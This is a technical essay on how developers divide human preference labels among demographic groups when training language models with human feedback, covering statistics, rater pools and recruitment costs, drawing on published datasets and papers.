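Some of these results depend on labels having the same variance in every group. If labels from group k have variance vₖ, the best shares for estimating the population average are proportional to gₖ√vₖ, and the best shares for protecting the worst-estimated group are proportional to vₖ. The D-optimal shares stay equal. *Optimal Designs for Prediction in Two Treatment Groups Random Coefficient Regression Models* (2018) considers two groups whose members also differ from one another. In that setting, the group with more varied members should get more than half of the participants, and equal group sizes are fairly efficient only when members vary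 little. Unequal recruitment costs would also change the shares.

### A group that is 2% of the population

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 labels, each from a different person, and one group makes up 2% of the population. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, assuming opinion within each group is evenly split.

| Allocation | Labels from the 2% group | Error for the 2% group | Error for the 98% group | Error for the population average |
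|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Square root | 125 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Equal | 500 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With 20 labels, a 95% confidence interval for the small group runs from about 28% to 72%, so the developer learns almost nothing about which response that group prefers. Equal allocation cuts the small group's error to a fifth, but makes the population average as uncertain as it would be with only 520 proportionally allocated labels. The square-root allocation cuts the small group's error by more than half and sacrifices much less precision in the average, equivalent to losing about 9% of the labels.

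These figures assume that the developer weights each group by its share of the population when computing the average. Suppose 30% of the large group and 80% of the small group prefer the first response, so the true average is 31%. Equal allocation without reweighting would give 55%, and the first response would wrongly appear to have majority support. Training a single reward model on the unweighted labels leads to the same error, because the model's target depends on the mix of raters. Under equal allocation, each label from the large group needs a weight of 1.96 and each label from the small group a weight of 0.04.

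Data cannot determine which allocation is right. Proportional allocation suits a developer who wants every person to count equally in one average, while equal allocation treats errors about small and large groups as equally bad. The D-optimal allocation depends on the list of groups. If the developer divides the 98% into two groups, the small group's share of the labels falls from a half to a third. If the developer divides the 98% into 49 groups of 2% each, equal and proportional allocation are the same. Drawing up the list is therefore part of the judgment about whose preferences count. Whether demographic groups are the right ones to use is a separate question.

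A dataset can combine the two rules. *PLURAL* (2026), which turns answers from a values survey into synthetic preference data, takes 100 respondents from each of 20 countries but samples in proportion to sex, age and education within each country.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) measured the trade-off on real ratings of how offensive people of different ages found Reddit comments. GPT-5.2 rated all 1,000 items, and the researchers used 200 human ratings to correct its errors. Directing more of the human ratings to groups that the model predicted badly raised the number from people aged 50 or over from 21.6 to 25.8 on average, and reduced the error for that group from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But the average error across three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points.

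The error for people aged 18 to 34 tripled, from 2.4 to 7.3 points, although they lost only about two ratings, too few to explain the increase. A likelier cause is the estimator, which weights each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection and becomes noisy when those chances are uneven. Mehrotra and colleagues also note that their rule gives extra ratings to any group whose members disagree with each other, even if the group already has enough.

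### Partial pooling between groups

Twenty labels are too few to estimate one percentage well, let alone thousands of reward weights. Partial pooling helps by combining a group's own labels with what other groups' labels suggest. Suppose that groups' shares vary around an overall share μ with variance τ². If μ is well known, the best estimate for a group with n labels is

λ × (the group's observed share) + (1 − λ) × μ, where λ = n/(n + v/τ²).

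If groups typically differ from μ by 10 percentage points, then v/τ² = 0.25/0.01 = 25, so pooling reduces each group's error as much as 25 extra labels would. For the group with 20 labels, the typical error falls from 11.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Because every group starts with the equivalent of 25 labels, the square-root rule now gives the 2% group 106 labels instead of 125.

But pooling also pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards those for everyone else. If μ is 50% and the small group's true share is 80%, its pooled estimate averages only 63% with 20 labels, 75% with 125 and 79% with 500. A small group with unusual preferences therefore still needs extra labels, and pooling helps most when groups are fairly similar.

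Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) applied a form of partial pooling to individual raters in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*. Their model uses one classifier for everyone but adds a learned vector for each rater to the text's features, with a penalty that keeps these vectors short. They compared it with a model that has a separate output layer for each rater and with a model trained only on majority labels. They measured how well each model predicted individual raters' labels using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

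On offensive tweets, the pooled model scored 69.7, the majority model 66.8 and the model with separate layers 61.9. On an irony dataset with about 200 labels per rater, the order was the same, but the scores were within about two points of each other. The model with separate layers did worst on all three datasets, which suggests that most raters had given too few labels to fit separate parameters for them.

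### What raters are for

The choice of target depends on why a developer consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of their role: extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension account, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases that the developer has no time to decide. The target is the developer's θ, so the consistency model from the earlier section fits, and group shares do not matter. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, as aligning it to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly by agreement with their own labels. The case for extension is strongest for questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds and clearly remains responsible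 for the result.

On the evidence account, raters' judgments are reasons to believe a particular answer to a question, and the best allocation depends on the question. For a medication dose, a developer should ask people with medical knowledge. To find out what harms a response could cause, it should ask a wide range of people, because those affected may notice harms that outsiders miss. A group that makes up 2% of the population may be the only one to recognize a particular harm, so group size is a poor guide to how many labels to collect from each group. If the question is whether a community finds a phrase offensive, the community's opinion is the fact to estimate, so a representative pool and proportional allocation make sense. The evidence account is strongest where a standard exists independently of the developer and the developer has no special insight into it.

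On the authority account, raters help decide how the model should behave, and the developer has reason to follow them even when it disagrees. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose authority comes from being randomly selected and representing the population. This account is most convincing on political questions where reasonable people persistently disagree, because a few employees would otherwise settle them for everyone who uses the model. One objection is that the developer writes the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne replies that organizations can be bound by bodies they create if they consent to it, as governments are by independent agencies.

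Reweighting is also harder to justify when raters have authority. With equal allocation in the 2% example, reweighting makes each label from the large group count 49 times as much as one from the small group. This is harmless in a survey estimate but an odd rule for a legislature. The alternatives are to select members in proportion to population, or to give minorities more influence than their share of the population and defend that choice openly. Coyne notes that some people favor the second option when a group would otherwise be too small to have much say.

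Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different qualities, using the extension account for style, for example, and the authority account for political controversies. The accounts can conflict if a developer mixes them. For instance, removing raters who disagree with the company destroys the independence that the authority account requires. Developers who collect data separately must still decide how much each quality should count in the final model, and Coyne suggests asking which of the three accounts should govern that decision too.

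### Choosing raters for their views

The allocations above require the developer to know which group each rater belongs to. Developers can also choose raters by how they have labeled so far. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats this as a separate step in active selection, after choosing what to label.

In experiments by van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, an algorithm picked a text and then one rater to label it. The researchers compared random raters with three rules:

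- **Rare label:** choose the rater who has most often given whichever label is rarest so far.
- **Unfamiliar text:** choose the rater whose earlier texts are least like the new one.
- **Unusual rater:** choose the rater whose labeling history least resembles those of the other available raters.

The table shows results on 990 conversations from DICES, the dataset of safety judgments, with texts picked at random. The distribution error measures how far the predicted shares of answers are from the true ones. The last column shows the error for the 10% of raters whose answers the model predicts worst.

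| Raters asked | Labels saved | F1 score | Distribution error | Error for worst-predicted raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available | 0.1% | 59.1 | 0.112 | 0.425 |
| One, at random | 36.8% | 53.2 | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| One, rare label | 32.7% | 55.5 | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| One, unfamiliar text | 35.5% | 61.0 | 0.103 | 0.447 |
| One, unusual rater | 30.0% | 58.9 | 0.142 | 0.370 |

Van der Meer and colleagues report savings of up to about 40%, but choosing raters at random already saved 37%. Most of the saving therefore came from asking one person at a time instead of everyone. Choosing unusual raters reduced the error for the worst-predicted people but increased the overall error. It also exaggerated disagreement. When labeling ended, the labels showed about the right level of disagreement for only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% when raters were random.

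Rater selection had little effect on the other two datasets. Tweets about moral values had about four labels each and hate speech comments about three, compared with an average of 73 for DICES conversations. All the experiments reused existing labels, so with only three or four to choose from, the selection rules could hardly differ in which labels they picked. A developer who can ask anyone in a large pool for a label might see a bigger effect.

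In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) train a model with a separate output layer for each rater and use its predictions to decide which labels to buy. They tested this on two hate speech datasets, one of 1,120 tweets that all six raters had labeled and one of 27,665 posts with at least three labels each from a pool of 18 raters. With about 30% of the labels, one selection rule reached an F1 score of 52.3 for predicting the majority's answer, compared with 55.8 when using all the labels.

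This is only weak evidence for choosing raters by their views, because the rule behind that result selects texts on which the predicted votes differ and then collects labels from every available rater. Another rule selected individual raters by how uncertain their predicted answers were, but it worked well only with the pool of 18. On that dataset, random selection also led to about as accurate predictions of the majority's answer as any other rule. Separate output layers also need many labels from each person, so the raters have to remain available throughout the project.

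### Training for the worst-off group

Even well-chosen labels do little for a small group if training averages them with the labels of larger groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model fits the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. The paper also proves a lower bound on how far the resulting language model falls short of the best one for a given group. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences differ more from those of other groups.

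A test of this used two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, which is worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. More labels in the same proportions would not help, because the model was already learning the majority's preference correctly.

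Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts raters into groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their labels, refits the models and repeats. In the experiments, every rater was in the right group after four rounds. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the reward of whichever group is currently worst off:

maximize over language models: minₖ (average reward of group k) − penalty for moving away from the starting model.

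Max-min training is the counterpart of protecting the worst-estimated group. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting version according to the minority's preferences, for three pairs of simulated groups. The max-min model was also trained with equal numbers of raters from each group.

| Pair of groups | One reward model, 10:1 | One reward model, 1:1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
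| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Balancing the raters raised the minority's win rate by 7 to 8 points, and max-min training added another 2 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Max-min training also requires comparing reward levels between groups, which preference labels do not allow. *MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min objective is a weighted sum of the groups' rewards under the least favorable weights. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves every preference probability unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. The developer therefore has to fix a common zero, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model, and this choice is another judgment about fairness. Estimation error is also a problem, because if the worst-off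 group has only 20 labels, training may optimize for noise in that group's reward model.

Later work links training more closely to the allocation of labels. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that separating reward learning by type of preference narrowed the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, address the budget directly. A language model predicts each person's choices, and human labels replace the predictions for a fifth of the comparisons. The algorithm repeatedly buys the label with the largest value of roughly

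(expected error removed) × (the person's weight) × (the person's current accuracy + ε)^(ρ − 1),

where ε is a fixed positive constant (0.5 in the experiments). With ρ = 1, the algorithm maximizes weighted average accuracy. Lower values of ρ favor people whose preferences the data represent badly, and a sufficiently negative ρ gives the max-min allocation if that allocation is unique.

Ding and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic preferences of people described by short profiles. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, with ρ = 1, gave them more than a third of the labels and raised the accuracy of their data by 9 to 10 percentage points. With ρ = −5, the same doubling still gave them a gain of about 4 points over equal weights, and average accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 points.

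These differences almost disappeared once a language model was trained on the data. Across four settings of the weights and ρ, each measure of how well the trained model predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. So in this experiment, picking comparisons that the language model predicted badly mattered more than the priority given to each person.

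A model with access to users' group memberships can also respond differently to different users, so it doesn't need one compromise for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train such a model on one comparison per person, even when groups overlap. They measure distortion, the welfare a group would get from its best fixed mix of responses divided by the welfare it actually gets. In a test with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a standard method that learns the population's overall preference and serves everyone alike. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with random choice than with the standard method.

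Groups still compete for labels under this approach. The main term in each group's error bound is proportional to 1/√(T·gₖ), where T·gₖ is the expected number of people sampled from the group. In a random sample of 1,000 people, that number is 20 for a group that makes up 2% of the population, and halving the group's bound would take a total sample of about 4,000.

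## Who the raters are and what their demographics predict

A developer can divide labels among groups only if the rater pool contains people from each group. Doing so helps only if members of a group tend to prefer similar responses. Several companies and researchers have surveyed their raters, and other studies have tested how well age, gender, ethnicity or politics predicts a person's labels.

### The early pools

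OpenAI trained InstructGPT on labels from about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. About half of the 19 were Southeast Asian, 17% were American, roughly three quarters were under 35, and 89% had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about 5 percentage points in these figures.

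OpenAI selected these people by their agreement with the researchers, not to represent a population. It used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement both for flagging sensitive text and for ranking responses. For legal reasons, the company could not hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

An agreement test can narrow the range of values in a rater pool even if it doesn't change the pool's demographics. Suppose candidates usually agree with the researchers on 80% of comparisons. One candidate holds the opposite view on a subject that makes up a tenth of the test, and agrees on only 20% of those comparisons but 80% of the rest. This candidate's overall agreement is 74%, just below the cutoff.

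Anthropic's HH-RLHF data also came mostly from a small core of raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes about 30 "select" workers who regularly received high-priority tasks, and a larger general group that mainly tried to provoke harmful responses. The demographic survey covers 28 select workers and 115 general ones. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 28 select workers provided more than 80% of the feedback. One of the 28 was Black, one was Hispanic and none was 55 or older. Zhang and colleagues count 115 raters in the dataset, apparently only the general group.

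In other early projects, too, a few workers produced much of the data. In *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions by searching the web, the busiest five of 56 contractors supplied about half the data. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 of 324 US crowdworkers wrote about 80% of the attacks on Anthropic's models. Two thirds of these crowdworkers had a college degree, compared with one third of the US population.

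When a few busy raters supply a large share of the labels, a pool is less informative than its size suggests. The earlier variance formula includes the term σ²ᵣ/R for R raters who share the work equally. If rater j supplies a share sⱼ of the labels, this term becomes σ²ᵣ Σ sⱼ², so the pool is equivalent to only 1/Σ sⱼ² raters with equal shares. Each result in the table is an upper limit because it is calculated with equal shares within the busy group and within the rest.

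| Project | People | Concentration of work | Equally busy raters it is worth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | 5 people did about 50% | 18 |
| HH-RLHF | 143 surveyed | 28 people did over 80% | 43 |
| Red teaming | 324 | 50 people did about 80% | 77 |

### Broader pools

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023 to include more kinds of people. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They sought census-matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States, and similar numbers from each region elsewhere. Even so, 65% of the participants were White, 59% had at least a bachelor's degree and 48% lived in one of those two countries. All participants had to be fluent in English.

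The recruitment platform limited what regional quotas could achieve. Every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94% of the participants born in the Middle East came from Israel. PRISM's results for these regions therefore mostly describe one country each.

Matching the census was also difficult because some groups are so small that a sample of 300 would need less than one person from them. For Black women aged 18 to 24, the number is 0.83. Kirk and colleagues resampled their data to get closer to the census, which left 243 people in the British sample and 230 in the American one. The shares of some combinations of age, gender and ethnicity still differed from the census by up to about 7 percentage points.

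Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from deliberately varied responses, has more raters than PRISM and more labels from each. Its 3,603 raters in five countries each made a median of 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore use it to study both how people divide on a prompt and what one person tends to prefer. Zhang and colleagues balanced subsets totaling 2,215 raters on age, gender and ethnicity. They do not call these subsets representative because, unlike their survey of 15,000 people, the subsets do not also match education and region.

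OpenAI has asked the public how its models should behave, rather than only paying contractors for labels. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes its models' intended behavior, and used the disagreements to propose changes to the document.

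The participants also wrote and rated criteria for good responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides these criteria for 986 prompts in two versions. The full version has about 15,000 criteria, some of which conflict. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives in the participant pool. For example, for a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a criterion that the response give relevant Islamic context, but the core version omits it.

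Even a pool of 1,000 raters can leave only a few people on each prompt. In CoVal, about 17 people contributed to each prompt. If they were a random sample of the pool, a group that makes up 2% of the pool would have nobody on 71% of the prompts.

In a follow-up study with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones, participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The rate was about the same for both versions of the criteria and both groups of participants. This suggests that the dropped criteria rarely changed a typical person's choice, though they may still have mattered to the people who wrote them.

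### What the surveys leave out

These sources do not describe the people whose labels train current commercial models. The surveys of company contractors date from 2020 to 2022, and OpenAI's 2025 figures cover participants in its public-input project, not the contractors who label its training data. To assess a commercial pool, an outsider would need to know how many raters it has, how the company selects them and what share of the labels each one provides.

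Correcting a skewed dataset requires demographic information linked to each label, not just totals for the whole group of raters. Anthropic's survey was anonymous, and the public HH-RLHF data do not identify raters, so nobody outside the company can reweight the labels by age or check whether men and women disagreed. PRISM links each rating to a participant's profile, which allows these analyses but creates some privacy risk because the profiles and conversations contain personal details.

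### When a sample chooses the model

Kirk and colleagues used these profiles to test how the choice of raters affects other people. They drew samples of PRISM's participants in one country and, for each sample, selected the language model with the highest average rating. Some samples were 10 to 100 people from the census-matched sample, and others were 100 people who were all men, all White or all at least 45 years old. They then measured how well each selected model suited various groups in that country, using its average rating and how often people had chosen it.

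Smaller samples were more likely to result in a worse model being chosen, as chance alone would predict. For example, if 60% of people prefer model A to model B, a majority vote in a random sample of 10 people favors model B 27% of the time, with ties broken at random. With 100 people, this happens 2% of the time.

Choosing models with raters from only one demographic group usually lowered the welfare of people outside that group. In the United States, models chosen by 100 men were less popular with the whole population than models chosen by a representative sample of 100 people. Models chosen by 100 White raters were better for the whole population than those chosen by the representative sample, but worse for people who were not White.

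The result for White raters arises partly because PRISM's American sample contained too many White people even after rebalancing, so the whole population in this test resembled the White sample more closely than the real one would. The test also involved only a few hundred Americans and 21 models from 2023. It still shows that a better average can hide a loss for a minority. No model came close to suiting everyone. Even the most popular one was people's first choice in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared.

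The evidence on regional tastes is weaker. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. Chance could explain much of these shifts, because only 60 participants were born in Asia and even random samples of 100 people produced different orders for the top ten models.

Raters can also affect which comparisons a dataset contains. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. Older people asked more often about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Of the estimated links between identity and topic, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. A narrower pool would therefore have provided a different mix of prompts as well as different labels.

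### Bias that more labels cannot remove

Sampling error shrinks as a developer buys more labels, but an error caused by the wrong mix of people does not. Suppose one group makes up 80% of the pool and 50% of the population, and its members prefer the first response 10 percentage points more often than everyone else. The unweighted average is then off by

(0.80 − 0.50) × 10 = 3 percentage points.

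If 54% of the large group and 44% of the other group prefer the first response, the average is 49% in the population and 52% in the pool. Most people therefore prefer the second response, but the labels favor the first. Collecting more labels from the same pool only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

The table shows the typical error in percentage points, which for the skewed pool is √(bias² + standard error²). These values apply when every label comes from a different person and opinion is split almost evenly.

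| Labels | Representative pool | Skewed pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

About 280 labels from a representative pool are as accurate as an unlimited number from the skewed one.

Reweighting can remove this bias if the developer knows who gave each label. Labels from the overrepresented group get a weight of 0.625 and the others get 2.5. By the variance formula from the previous section, 1,000 reweighted labels give an estimate as precise as 640 labels from a representative pool would. The standard error rises from 1.6 points to 2.0, which is worth accepting to remove a bias of 3 points.

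Weighting cannot add the views of a group that is absent, such as people over 55 among HH-RLHF's select workers. Weighting by age also doesn't correct for other differences among people of the same age. Older people who work on Prolific may have different preferences from older people who rarely go online, and giving the Prolific workers more weight does not add the views of those who are rarely online.

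### How much variation demographics explain

The precision gained from quotas, a common reason for using them, is limited by how much of the variation in labels the quota variables explain. If demographics explain a share η of the variance in labels, proportional quotas reduce the variance of the average from v/T to (1 − η)v/T, where v is the variance of a single label and T is the number of labels. For two groups of equal size and a question that splits people about evenly, η is the square of the difference between the groups' rates of choosing a given answer. A difference of 10 percentage points explains 0.10² = 1% of the variance, so 1,000 labels with quotas are as precise as about 1,010 without them.

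This is the same 10-point difference that biased the skewed pool by 3 points. So when demographics explain only 1% of the variation in labels, quotas do little for precision, but a skewed pool can still bias the results.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) analyzed how people labeled social media posts about US elections and found small associations between labels and demographics. Cramér's V between political ideology and calling a post hate speech was 0.17. When the label is yes or no, V² is the share of variance explained, so ideology explained about 3% of the variance in hate speech labels. Even this may be too high, because the test treats repeated labels from one person as independent. But the total variance includes differences between posts, so ideology could explain a larger share of the differences between people.

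When each rater gives many labels, individual quirks can look like group differences. Suppose each person gives 50 labels and differences between raters account for 8% of the variance, as in the earlier budget example. The variance of a group's average is then 1 + 49 × 0.08 ≈ 4.9 times what it would be with independent labels. A test that treats the labels as independent therefore uses a standard error less than half the correct size.

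Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, avoided the problem by estimating a separate baseline for each rater and each text. They studied ratings of hate speech and offensive language, and reported full results for two datasets, one with 262 raters and one with 1,385. No rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own in either dataset. An earlier analysis of the smaller dataset had found effects of gender and age, but Maurer and colleagues suggest this may be because it didn't estimate a separate baseline for each rater.

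Their method also pulls small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero, so their test could miss a modest difference between groups. Maurer and colleagues cite earlier studies that found differences by country, race, gender or age, and others that did not. They list *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) among the studies that found no convincing evidence that demographics improve predictions of individual labels. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members.

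Preferences between responses may follow a similar pattern, since the five countries in Zhang and colleagues' survey looked alike despite the variety within each.

### Differences that cancel on average

Demographics can strongly influence ratings in ways that disappear when researchers average over texts. Maurer and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which conservative raters, compared with other raters, gave lower toxicity ratings to anti-Black statements but higher ratings to texts in African American English. If a dataset contained both kinds of text in the right proportions, conservatives and others would have the same average rating.

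Maurer and colleagues found interactions of this kind in their own data. Hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. Raters' attitudes, such as whether they saw hate speech as a problem, also strongly influenced ratings across the datasets. But the patterns varied a lot between datasets, so a developer could not safely assume they would hold for a new task.

In preference data, interactions are the only demographic effects that matter. A main effect would mean that one group picks whichever response comes first more often, which reveals nothing about the responses if their order is random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two groups with weights θ₁ and θ₂ differ in their log odds on a pair by

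(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀz.

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of z and therefore of this difference. The difference averages to zero over random orders, even for the religious and secular raters in the earlier example, who disagree sharply. To find out whether demographics matter, a developer has to test whether they change the weights on features such as religious content or length.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) predicts ratings of online comments with a classifier that has a feature for each combination of a word and a demographic category. The same word can therefore raise the predicted label for one group and lower it for another. The paper also reports that telling a language model more about a rater's demographics can reduce the model's agreement with human labels.

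A difference between groups can also be consistent without being large. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels of four small language models with those of human raters on four datasets of harmful content. All four models diverged systematically from raters in sub-Saharan Africa. This is a reason to include raters from that region, but it does not show how much of the variation between people is explained by region.

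Most of this evidence comes from ratings of harmful language. Demographics could predict more about some preferences, such as how to discuss religion, and less about others, such as how long an answer should be.

### Demographic groups or measured preferences

Demographics predict labels only weakly, which is a problem for the earlier method of giving each group its own weights. Suppose half the population wants religious answers and half wants secular ones, with weights of 2 and −2 on religious content. The developer doesn't know which camp each person is in, but knows that the religious camp includes 60% of demographic group A and 40% of an equally large group B.

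When two responses differ by 1 in religious content and are otherwise the same, group A picks the more religious one 58% of the time and group B 42%. Fitting one weight per group gives about 0.3 for group A and −0.3 for group B, although no rater has a weight near either value. A model tailored to group A would slightly favor religious answers, but that preference would be too weak for 60% of the group and in the wrong direction for the other 40%.

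A rater's own labels are much more informative than their demographics. The table compares three things a developer might know about a rater before asking for a new label on religious content.

| What the developer knows | Chance of guessing the rater's camp | Share of variance explained in the new label |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic group | 60% | 2% |
| One earlier label on religious content | 88% | 34% |
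| The camp itself | 100% | 58% |

A majority vote over three of a rater's earlier labels on different pairs identifies the rater's camp correctly 96% of the time. These labels cost money, and the developer has to know which differences between responses divide people. But grouping raters by their choices avoids assuming that people of the same age or ethnicity want the same thing.

A questionnaire about values may be less reliable than it seems. Before the conversations in PRISM, participants rated how important they found qualities such as factuality, creativity and reflecting their values. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular response. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the task design may have interfered, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that people misreport their values. Still, it is safer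 to group raters by how they compare a few pairs of responses than by a survey alone.

Demographics still help a developer decide whom to recruit, because the developer can't observe people's choices before they join. Weighting also requires demographics, since a census counts people by age and gender but not by whether they want religious answers. A developer could ask each person in a census-matched sample of 1,000 to make three comparisons on religious content, estimate how many people are in the camp that wants religious answers and how many are in the camp that doesn't, and correct for the 4% whom the majority of their three choices puts in the wrong camp. The developer could then use these sizes to weight a larger pool that doesn't match the census, provided that people in the pool have preferences similar to those of others in the same camp.

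## The cost of recruiting rare perspectives

A developer can screen for people who want religious answers by asking each person to make three comparisons on religious content. If each comparison costs 50 cents, screening one person costs $1.50. The developer then spends an average of $3 for each such person it finds if half the population wants religious answers, and $75 if only 2% do.

### The parts of the price

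Suppose it costs s to recruit and screen one person, a share q of people qualify, and each rater who qualifies gives m labels at a price of l each. The developer screens 1/q people to find one rater, so a label costs

s/(qm) + l.

Suppose screening one person with a question or two costs s = $0.20, and each label costs a further l = $0.50. A label from the general public, where everyone qualifies, then costs $0.70 if each person gives only one. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, the developer has to screen 50 people on average to find one member, which costs $10, so a single label costs $10.50. If each member gives 13 labels instead, the $10 is spread across all 13 and the cost per label falls to $1.27.

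### How many labels to ask of each person

Extra labels from the same person are cheap, but they all reflect that person's tastes. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people in one neighborhood. Kalton and Anderson, in a 1986 review of the subject, *Sampling Rare Populations*, give the standard formula for the loss of precision. If ρ is the correlation between two labels from one rater, then m labels from that rater are worth

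m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

labels from different people. Call these effective labels. Dividing a rater's total cost, s/q + ml, by this number gives the cost of one effective label:

(s/q)(1 − ρ)/m + lρm + terms that do not depend on m.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest number of labels per person:

m = √[(s/q)(1 − ρ)/(lρ)].

With ρ = 0.1, the answer is about 2 for the general public and 13 for the 2% group. The last row of the table uses 67 labels, the median in Community Alignment.

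| Labels per person | General public, cost per effective label | 2% group, cost per effective label | People from the 2% group for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.70 | $10.50 | 95 |
| 2 | $0.66 | $6.05 | 91 |
| 5 | $0.76 | $3.50 | 80 |
| 13 | $1.13 | $2.79 | 61 |
| 25 | $1.73 | $3.06 | 44 |
| 67 | $3.82 | $4.93 | 23 |

The rare group costs 15 times as much as the public when each person gives one label, but about four times as much when each group uses its best number of labels per person.

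Collecting many labels from each person risks letting a few people represent the whole group. One person's labels are worth at most 1/ρ effective labels, or 10 in this example, however many they give. The limit is much lower on questions that divide the group. Suppose half the members favor religious answers, half favor secular ones, and each person picks the kind they favor 88% of the time. Two labels from one person on that subject then have a correlation of 0.58, so each person's labels are worth at most 1.7 effective labels, and the formula gives 4 labels per person instead of 13.

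A developer rarely knows ρ in advance, and it differs between subjects, so it is safer to ask each person for fewer labels than the formula gives. With ρ = 0.1, asking for 8 labels instead of 13 raises the cost of an effective label by only 7%, and $1,000 pays for 71 people instead of 61. Asking for more labels makes sense if the developer wants to learn each person's own preferences, because the formula is meant for estimating the group's average.

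### Dividing the budget when groups differ in price

If some groups cost more than others, the shares derived earlier for equal costs no longer apply. Kalton and Anderson give the classical rule for estimating a population average:

labels from a group ∝ (group's share of the population × standard deviation) / √cost.

An expensive group gets a smaller share of the labels than its share of the population. The average depends little on a small group, so money spent on cheaper labels reduces the error more.

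D-optimality leads to a different allocation when each group has its own parameters. The designer maximizes Σ log nₖ, where nₖ is the number of labels from group k, subject to a budget Σ cₖnₖ = B. At the maximum, 1/nₖ is proportional to the price per label cₖ, so the designer spends the same amount, cₖnₖ, on every group. An expensive group again gets fewer labels, but group size no longer affects the allocation.

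The table shows $1,000 divided between the 2% group and everyone else, using the cheapest number of labels per person for each group. Errors are standard errors in percentage points, assuming opinion is evenly split.

| Aim | Spent on the 2% group | People from the 2% group | Error for the 2% group | Error for the 98% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise population average | $40 | 2 | 13.2 | 1.3 |
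| D-optimality | $500 | 30 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Equal precision for both groups | $809 | 49 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A developer who wants only the population average would thus recruit two members of the rare group. That allocation makes sense only if the developer has to recruit the groups separately, for example because they speak different languages. If one recruitment drive reaches everyone, a plain random sample is better. For $1,000, it would include 833 people who give two labels each, about 17 of them from the rare group, and its average would be slightly more precise.

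Shared recruitment also makes the D-optimal plan cheaper. Finding 30 members of the rare group requires screening about 1,500 people, and those who don't qualify can label for the majority without a second recruitment charge. The $500 budgeted for the majority then buys one label from each of 1,000 people, which is worth about a third more than what the same money would buy if the majority were recruited separately.

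### What raters cost in practice

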